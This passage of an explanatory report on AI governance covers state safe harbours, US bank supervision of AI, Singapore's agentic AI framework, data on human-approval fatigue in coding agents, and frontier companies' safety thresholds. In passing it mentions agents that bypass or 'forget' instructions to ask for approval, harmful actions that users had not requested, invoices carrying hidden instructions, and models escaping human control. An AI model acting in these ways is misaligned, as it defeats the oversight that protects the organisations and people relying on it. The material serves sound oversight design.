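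Neither law gives companies time to adapt when NIST revises its framework. If NIST finalised version 2.0 on a Monday and a lender discovered a violation on the Tuesday, under Colorado's wording the lender would have had to comply with a text that was one day old. Legislators could avoid this by accepting either version for a year after a revision. Companies can protect themselves somewhat by recording which version they used for each approval, and why.

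A state law that refers to future versions of NIST's framework also lets a federal agency change what the law rewards. NIST already has orders to remove references to diversity. If it also dropped testing for bias, a company could skip those tests and still follow the latest version. Colorado required alternative frameworks to be at least as strict as its act, but apparently did not require this of NIST's framework. A safer design would specify a version in the law and let the attorney general approve each new one after public comment.

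### Arguments for and against safe harbours

"Reasonable care" is vague, so a named framework gives companies a starting point for working out what they must do to comply. States with few AI specialists can also rely on NIST's work, and a company that operates in several states can use one programme for all of them.

The argument for protecting companies that discover their own violations is stronger. Without protection, a lender may avoid comparing its approval rates for men and women, because the results could become evidence against it. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI Here* explains that Colorado's defence was meant to spare companies litigation if they proactively found and cured problems, or showed that they followed a recognised framework. The act was stricter, because a company that followed a framework also had to discover and cure the violation.

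The main objection is that the NIST framework is too loose for anyone to pass or fail. A court would have to decide what compliance means, probably with expert witnesses on both sides, and the promised certainty would come only after years of cases. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify, but a certificate does not prove that results are fair.

A safe harbour can also leave victims to bear the loss. Neither Colorado's 2024 act nor the Texas act specifies whether curing a violation includes reconsidering people the system has already turned down. A lender might fix its model for future applicants but leave the 440 women without loans.

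These objections are good reasons to narrow the protection but not to abandon it. A legislature could protect only companies that test their results for each group, report what they find, and offer a new decision to everyone affected. Colorado's 2024 act came closer to this than Texas's did, though how well it would have worked will remain unknown. It required the yearly check, a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination, and a cure.

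### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a process to discourage and challenge state AI laws, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) explains. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws. Colorado's law was the only one the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

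The federal government's intervention in xAI's lawsuit appears to have been its first attempt under the order to have a court strike down a state AI law. Colorado repealed the act three weeks later, so the administration got much of what it wanted without a judgment. It is unclear how much the administration contributed to the repeal, because Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed the act in 2024 and attempts to amend it had failed in 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts.

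The Texas act is less vulnerable to the Justice Department's argument because it does not require companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. Even so, Governor Greg Abbott wrote in a statement attached to the act that state agencies would have to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law came to prohibit states from enforcing AI rules.

Congress can override state laws directly, which lawyers call pre-emption. Republicans revived the idea in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft with three years of pre-emption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for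 3 Years* (2026). The draft threatens California's and New York's laws on developers of the most capable models more than Colorado's rules for lenders and employers, although it might affect the duties Colorado places on suppliers.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would raise the question of what a company must show to prove it was careful, which Colorado tried to answer in 2024.

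## Bank supervision in the United States

Bank supervisors can ask about a faulty AI system before it harms anyone, whereas an attorney general usually hears about it only afterward. Federal examiners work with the largest US banks all year and can demand a system's test results and the name of whoever approved it. Their questions lead banks to take guidance more seriously, even though no bank is legally obliged to follow it.

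The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share most of the remaining federal work. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI.

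### The 2011 guidance on models

Banks relied on mathematical models long before chatbots existed. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

Under SR 11-7, a bank that used a model to estimate how likely a borrower was to default would list it in an inventory of all its models. People who had not developed the model would then validate it. Glacis' *What is SR 11-7?* explains that validation meant checking the theory behind the model, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. The board and senior management were ultimately responsible for the bank's model risk.

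The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises when the model launches has the wrong incentives, and one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence. If managers can ignore the validator's report, the validator lacks influence. This standard is stricter than NIST's Measure 1.3, which a colleague from another team could satisfy. The independent reviewers in US federal agencies might also lack influence, because an official may disregard their comments.

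*Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025) gives the example of the "London Whale", in which traders at JPMorgan Chase changed a model to reduce the risk it reported. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades in 2012. It had a separate group to review models, but this formal independence did not give the reviewers enough influence to slow the process down. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the group had hurried its review under pressure.

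SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but the industry found it burdensome. After the agencies replaced it in 2026, Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said the guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor.

### The revision of April 2026

The three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, still covers validation, monitoring, governance and clear roles, but leaves more to each bank's judgement. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes an exception for urgent business needs,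 which in effect lets the bank waive this step itself if it has other controls to compensate.

The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so a bank has less reason to treat it as law.

Bulletin 2026-13 covers complex quantitative methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. This would normally include a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants or flags suspicious payments, but not software that only follows fixed rules, as Michigan's MiDAS did. The bulletin also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving".

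The agencies had a practical reason for leaving them out. Banks had struggled to determine whether a language model counted as a "model" under the old guidance, and RiskTemplate describes validators applying yearly reviews to systems that updated in real time. But the exclusion left banks with detailed guidance for conventional credit scores and very little for agents that could move money. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. The agencies noted only that existing governance practices should inform the controls on such tools, and said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

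Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was less worried about the lack of rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), he argued that examiners could use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for AI. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so it largely fills the gap that Bulletin 2026-13 left. It covers ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

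The framework has 16 components in six groups, or "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear in two of them.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong? | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents improper or unsafe actions? | Human in the loop and human on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
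| Oversight | Who monitors the system, and who is accountable for its use? | Governance and accountability; human in the loop and human on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

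The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how far the system acts in place of a person) and by the degree of human oversight, all of which matter much more than the technology's sophistication.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's component on human oversight. The OCC uses "human in the loop" in the usual sense and describes "human on the loop" as active monitoring with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The word "practical" matters because an employee who is authorised to stop a payment agent but has to watch forty other screens lacks the ability to intervene.

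The right level of human involvement depends on factors such as the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and the volume of work. Volume makes the choice harder because a person can carefully approve 20 payments a day but not 20,000, even though the larger number can cause a much larger loss.

Under the accountability component, a bank's board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, assign responsibilities, and receive information about the most important systems. A complete inventory and "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates" may support this. For a payment agent, the head of payments could be the accountable executive, and the manager who runs the agent day to day could be the owner. Internal reports may also cover incidents and exceptions to controls. A board that received these reports could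 see whether managers kept bypassing the same gate.

### A drafting assistant and a payment agent

The OCC includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Its own comparison is between a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions and a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The simple agent could be riskier. The factors that Morrison Foerster lists for classifying a use show why:

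| Factor | Internal drafting assistant | Agent that can start payments |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A misleading memo, which a colleague may correct | Money leaves the wrong account or reaches the wrong person |
| Reversibility | Someone rewrites the memo | Recovery may depend on the recipient |
| Autonomy | Writes when an employee asks | Acts by itself within its limits |
| Permissions | Reads the documents staff give it | Uses the payment system |
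| Customer impact | Indirect, unless staff act on a mistake | Direct and immediate |
| Sensible tier | Low | High |

Employees checking the drafting assistant's text before using it, and the bank controlling which confidential documents the assistant can read, would usually be enough. The low tier applies only to that use. If managers later had the assistant write letters explaining loan refusals to customers, a mistake could mislead the customers and break the law. The OCC suggests that banks reassess a use after a material change such as this one.

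The payment agent needs tighter controls. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000 or to a new recipient, while employees monitor the rest. The agent can make four payments a minute, and the employees need 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. In that time it could make 60 payments of up to $5,000 each, so the bank could lose up to $300,000 even if its human oversight works as designed.

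A limit on total payments would help more than faster employees would. If the payment system blocked the agent from sending more than $50,000 in any hour, the loss could not exceed $50,000 as long as somebody stopped the agent within the hour. The limit has to be enforced outside the agent, since a faulty agent might not follow its instructions.

The OCC treats human oversight as a factor in classification, which creates a potential loophole. A bank could assign a reviewer to the payment agent, put the agent in a lower tier because of the reviewer, and then use the lower tier to justify not testing whether the reviewer catches anything. The Office of Personnel Management's argument about AI in federal hiring has a similar weakness. A bank can avoid the loophole by classifying each use as though nobody reviewed the outputs, and only then choosing the human checks.

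### What the framework requires of banks

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that, according to the OCC, the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and banks need not use it to assess themselves. The risk tiers and the considerations under each component are illustrative. A bank could organise its oversight quite differently without breaking any rule.

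The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate AI "risk appetite", a term close to risk tolerance. They may still set one, an option that Morrison Foerster's summary of the accountability component mentions. Otherwise, a bank would count a payment agent's mistakes under operational risk and a lending model's mistakes under credit or compliance risk.

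This avoids a second bureaucracy for AI, and the people who already manage payment risk probably know the most about payments. But nobody may see the total AI risk. If one supplier's model supports lending, fraud detection and customer service, a single bad update could cause problems in all three while each department reports only a small one. The OCC allows for links between categories but says it is not implying that banks must add up their AI risk.

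Under the OCC's general rule on guidance, published in federal regulations, examiners also may not issue a formal criticism for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the OCC will not base an enforcement action on such non-compliance. But examiners may refer to guidance, including in writing, for examples of safe and sound conduct. Banks must still operate safely and soundly and obey the law, whatever technology they use.

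Banks therefore have good reason to read the framework as a list of questions examiners are likely to ask. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that the framework is not legally binding but that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. US regulators had already been asking banks which advanced models they use, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them.

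### From an examiner's finding to a change

Suppose an examiner learns that a bank's payment agent paid 300 invoices twice over a weekend because the only employee who could suspend it was off duty. The examiner can write that the bank's payment controls are inadequate and expose it to losses, and can refer to the framework for an example of better practice, but cannot write that the bank violated the framework's component on human oversight.

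Examiners usually record such a finding as a "matter requiring attention", a written description of a deficiency that the bank has to correct. The bank would propose remedies, such as weekend cover and an hourly payment limit, with a deadline and someone responsible for each. Examiners would later check whether the remedies worked. If the bank did too little, the OCC could take formal enforcement action, which can include a legally binding order and fines. By that stage the weekend cover would be compulsory for this bank, although no rule requires it of banks in general.

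The OCC can also enforce risk governance standards for large banks. Its *1557-0321 Heightened Standards NPR Supporting Statement Filed with OMB* traces them to the financial crisis and describes minimum standards for a bank's risk governance and its board's oversight. If the board had never learned that the payment agent existed, the examiner could raise that as a failure of governance as well as of payment controls.

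This power narrowed in 2026. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes revised policies that focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. The OCC may still escalate against a large or complex bank over practices it would tolerate in a community bank. The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies* adds that the agency has removed reputation risk from its examinations. Examiners are therefore unlikely to issue a finding over a chatbot that harms only a bank's reputation.

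Focusing on material harm lets examiners spend their time on serious faults, but a fault that barely affects a bank can still harm a customer badly. If an AI system wrongly refused 50 mortgages, the lost business would hardly matter to a bank with $500 billion in assets, so an examiner would probably need to show that the bank had broken a lending or consumer law. Supervisors have strong powers over banks, but their findings are normally confidential, so the refused applicants might never hear about the examination.

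### The Treasury-backed framework

The financial industry has also produced a more detailed text for banks themselves. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, developed the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework with financial firms, and the US Treasury released it in February 2026. The voluntary framework turns the outcomes of the NIST framework into 230 control objectives, which describe what a firm's controls should achieve.

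Two hypothetical control objectives show the value of this step. NIST's Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication. A matching objective could be that every AI use has one named owner with written authority to suspend it. Govern 3.2 calls for an organisation to define and differentiate oversight roles. Here the objective could be that the bank specifies which outputs need approval and regularly tests whether the approvers catch errors. An internal auditor could ask for the owner's name or the latest test results and quickly see whether they exist.

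Control objectives suit banks because banks already employ auditors who work through such lists. They also help a bank prepare for an examiner, who is likely to ask for much of the same evidence. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the risk is that a bank can document every control and still run an inaccurate system. An examiner who found 300 duplicate payments would still pursue the problem even if the paperwork was complete.

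### Doubts about human in the loop

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned how much a human in the loop can achieve. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

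There is a good case for this view. Experiments have found that professional reviewers can miss a machine's errors or overrule its good advice, and someone who approves hundreds of actions a day is likely to tire. The reviewer is often a fairly junior employee who cannot change the workload or the software. A senior manager can change both, and can also lower the payment limit, hire more staff or switch the system off. Making that manager accountable for the results gives them a reason to use these powers.

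Accountability works mostly through the threat of later consequences and cannot bring back a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn, but requiring approval in advance can stop the payment from being made. A bank can use both safeguards, and an accountable manager would be well placed to decide which payments justify the delay of an approval and to fund tests of whether the approvals work.

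The United Kingdom requires this kind of personal accountability by law. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators approve the people who hold the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

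In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. After TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many had trouble using their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly and obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts an AI supplier's test results without checking them could face the same criticism.

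The reasonable steps test makes the regime fairer than blaming whoever is in charge. A manager who had insisted on independent tests, set payment limits and acted on warnings would have a defence even if the agent failed. The regime also shifts attention away from the junior employee who clicked "approve", the person most likely to end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

US regulators can also penalise individual bankers, but they have no equivalent system of approved managers with written statements of responsibility. The OCC only suggests that banks name accountable executives for AI. A bank could make a committee responsible for its payment agent, and an examiner would have to work out from emails and minutes which committee members should have acted.

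## Singapore's framework for AI agents

The OCC leaves US banks to choose how closely people should supervise an AI system. Singapore has published voluntary advice on that choice since 2020, for organisations of every kind. In 2026 it extended the advice to AI agents, which can act much faster than people can approve their actions.

### The 2020 framework

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published in 2020, describes three degrees of human involvement: human in the loop, human on the loop, and human out of the loop, where the system acts and nobody can override it. An organisation chooses among them by estimating the probability and severity of harm. For example, an online shop that recommends food can leave humans out of the loop, because a bad recommendation does little harm and the customer still decides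 what to buy.

In a footnote, PDPC added that organisations may consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. For example, Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Checking each one for ten seconds would require more than 800 people working at once. A poor allocation seldom hurts anyone, so Grab keeps people out of individual decisions and has them review the model's overall performance.

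Grab's case was easy because human review was both impractical and unimportant. The choice is harder when a system acts too often for people to check every action but a few of those actions could do serious harm. Many AI agents are like this, since a single task can involve reading a file, emailing a stranger and paying a bill.

### Limits set before the agent starts

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents, written by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), on 22 January 2026 (Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

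IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. If a furniture maker uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, removing the agent's access to payroll records shrinks its action-space, while making it follow a fixed sequence of checks reduces its autonomy.

IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs. Employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that the organisation can trace a payment to a particular agent and its supervisor.

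As with the bank's payment agent, software outside the agent should enforce these limits where possible, because a fraudster could hide a contrary instruction in an invoice. IMDA gives the same advice about human approval in its guidance on OpenClaw, the open-source agent described earlier, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use and a maximum total payment, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks anything outside it. If base salaries came to $500,000 and the margin was 5 per cent, the agent could not pay out more than $525,000, though it could still pay the wrong people within that total.

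### Who answers for an agent

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary. Several companies may contribute to one agent. In the furniture maker's case, a developer trained the underlying model, a software company built the invoice agent on it, and other firms provide tools such as an exchange-rate service. The furniture maker is the deployer, and its accounts staff are the users.

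Suppose the exchange-rate service sends a wrong figure and the agent overpays 30 foreign suppliers. Under IMDA's approach, the furniture maker is accountable for the agent's payments and has to correct them. Its contract with the service largely determines whether it can recover its losses. IMDA therefore advises deployers to set terms for security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool use. If a provider refuses, the deployer can choose another or limit what the agent does. IMDA does not propose how the companies should share a loss.

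IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities within the organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. The accounting firm PwC's Singapore office goes further for an agent that drafts internal reports, making one "use case owner" accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.

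IMDA also extends accountability to the people who use and oversee agents. It wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions, and to train employees so they can still do the work by hand. Extending accountability this way is reasonable for a finance director who can change the agent's limits, but a clerk who can change neither the limits nor the number of requests could easily end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

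### Choosing which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which a user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

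Dayos, a business software company, used similar criteria for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The resulting tiers resemble the OCC's. About 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, are easily reversed. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

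A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. IMDA advises against showing people long logs, and suggests letting them edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approval or rejection. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup, it explains where the copy will go and that the original will stay unchanged.

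But an agent that has misunderstood a task may also describe it wrongly. For the invoice agent, ordinary software should therefore fill in the key facts from the company's records, including the amount, the matching order and the date the supplier's bank details last changed.

### An agent that handles invoices

The furniture maker could classify some of its agent's actions as "logged", meaning that the agent acts without asking, but the company keeps a record that someone spot-checks and can use to reverse mistakes.

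| Action | Treatment | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and compare it with the order and delivery record | Automatic | None |
| Enter the invoice in the accounts | Logged | None; a bookkeeper checks a weekly sample |
| Ask a known supplier for a missing document | Logged | None; a bookkeeper checks a weekly sample |
| Schedule a normal payment below the threshold | Logged | None; the bookkeeper can cancel it before the evening bank transfer |
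| Schedule a normal payment above the threshold | Approved beforehand | Accounts manager |
| Pay an invoice that doesn't match its order or delivery | Approved beforehand | The employee who ordered the goods |
| Pay more than twice a supplier's usual amount | Approved beforehand | Accounts manager |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Approved beforehand | Head of purchasing, after phoning the supplier on a known number |

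The agent has no access to the tools for deleting records or raising its own limits, so nobody needs to approve those actions. The finance director sets the threshold and a ceiling on total daily payments, and is accountable for both.

IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so a strict reading of its advice would require approval for all of them. If a company receives 400 invoices a day and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals would take 20 hours a day. Holding payments until the evening makes them reversible for a few hours, which is a good reason to allow small ones without approval.

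Suppose 30 of the 400 invoices need approval whatever their size: 20 don't match, 6 involve a new supplier or bank account, and 4 are for unusual amounts. Of the other 370, 150 are above $1,000 and 30 are above $10,000.

| | Threshold of $1,000 | Threshold of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that don't depend on the threshold | 30 | 30 |
| Normal payments above the threshold | 150 | 30 |
| Total requests per day | 180 | 60 |
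| Time at three minutes each | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Normal payments without individual approval | 220 | 340 |

A fraudster who knew either threshold could stay under it by sending several smaller invoices, so the company also needs a daily limit for each supplier. If an approver is away, the payment should wait. IMDA similarly recommends that systems deny an action by default when they cannot reach a human supervisor.

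### Approval fatigue

The best numbers on how people handle such requests come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default setting, the agent asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

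Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know what the researchers were measuring, provides stronger evidence. During each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

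Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click through quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Even so, a 5 per cent catch rate is far too low for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

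Many users stop reviewing individual requests as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of this change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have moved from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop).

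People look harder at plans than at individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval and 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. They presumably rejected some plans over taste and not safety, but the rejections support IMDA's suggestion that people should review and edit a plan before the agent carries it out.

For the furniture maker, the lower threshold adds 120 approvals and six hours of work a day. If 1 per cent of those payments were wrong, there would be about 1.2 errors a day. Approvers who caught 60 per cent of them would spend about 8 hours for each error caught. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, as the testers did, they would spend about 37 hours, or roughly $1,500 in wages at $40 an hour. That could still be worthwhile if the money would otherwise be lost, but a regular supplier will usually refund an overpayment.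 This estimate also leaves out correct payments that approvers wrongly stopped, which the review formula given earlier would count.

The extra requests could also make approvers less careful with the six changes of supplier or bank account, where fraud is most likely. The higher threshold therefore looks better, as long as the daily limits work.

### Checking that approval works

IMDA advises organisations to audit their human approvals regularly. They can track how long people take to respond and how often they reject or change an agent's proposed action (the override rate). A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that people approve actions without checking them. Organisations can also look for individual approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

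These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If 1 per cent of the invoice agent's requests are wrong, a perfect approver will reject 1 per cent of all requests, the same override rate as an approver who rejects 1 per cent at random. Response times have a similar weakness, because an employee who knows about the audit can wait 30 seconds before clicking.

Planting errors, as Anthropic in effect did in its experiment, measures the catch rate directly. The furniture maker could insert one false request each working day, designed so that nobody is paid if it is approved. Reaching 100 would take about five months, so a small company will have only a rough estimate for some time. It could still learn fairly quickly that something was badly wrong, for instance if approvers missed nine of the first ten.

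### Whether human approval can scale

Critics argue that human approval will soon become unworkable because there will be too many agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, expects companies to deploy agents by the thousands. If 1,000 agents each made 50 requests a day, and each request took one minute to approve, a company would need more than 100 full-time approvers. They would be doing the kind of repetitive work that the testers did badly. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

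On this view, an organisation should put most of its effort into limiting what agents can reach, making their actions reversible, and using automated monitoring to block or report suspicious behaviour. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has moved towards this approach with its coding agents. It started with its own employees and lower-risk systems, and later let users run agents in isolated environments where the agents need approval less often.

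Anthropic made a similar change in August 2026, when an automated check replaced most permission requests by default for many Claude Code users. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval included serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, because business customers using the automated check completed about 25 per cent more code changes.

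The tester experiment gives little support to the usual argument for keeping a person as a backstop, which is that automated checks make mistakes too. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Having a person also review every request would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Some actions need a person who is accountable for them, however good the software is. Whether to stop paying a supplier close to bankruptcy depends partly on what the company owes a long-standing partner. A manager who makes that decision can explain it to the supplier and face consequences for it. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has recruiters and hiring managers decide on shortlists and final selections for a similar reason. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a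 business runs on.

This reply justifies far fewer approvals than companies often ask for. The finance director can be accountable for hundreds of small payments by setting limits on them, as Terminal 3's human resources director does for payroll. The head of purchasing can carefully check six changes to bank details a day, including making a phone call, which no approver could do for 400 invoices.

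### From guidance to testing and standards

In October 2026, IMDA announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, along with a guide to testing agents (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). The guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). A useful test for the furniture maker would be to submit an invoice with new bank details and see whether the agent sends it to the head of purchasing.

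Singapore's digital ministry said in October that existing guidelines already apply to the risks of agents (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). It was also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses at the time (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 4 November, a minister told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). Customers can already require a test by an accredited firm in their contracts, without waiting for a law.

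## Safety frameworks of the leading AI companies

Most of the organisations described so far use AI that someone else built. The companies that build the most capable systems, often called frontier models, have written their own voluntary frameworks. These focus on a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses a threshold needs certain safeguards. Someone then decides whether to keep training the model, let staff use it or release it.

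OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, with first proposing such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the companies' policies have in common, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools and access, discover new flaws in many well-defended systems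 and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model could do damage from inside OpenAI's own network before any customer uses it.

Some thresholds take a lot of judgement to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined gain of 9 times, then doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 81 times. Someone at Anthropic has to decide what the normal pace was and how much of the change came from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

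### Who decides at each company

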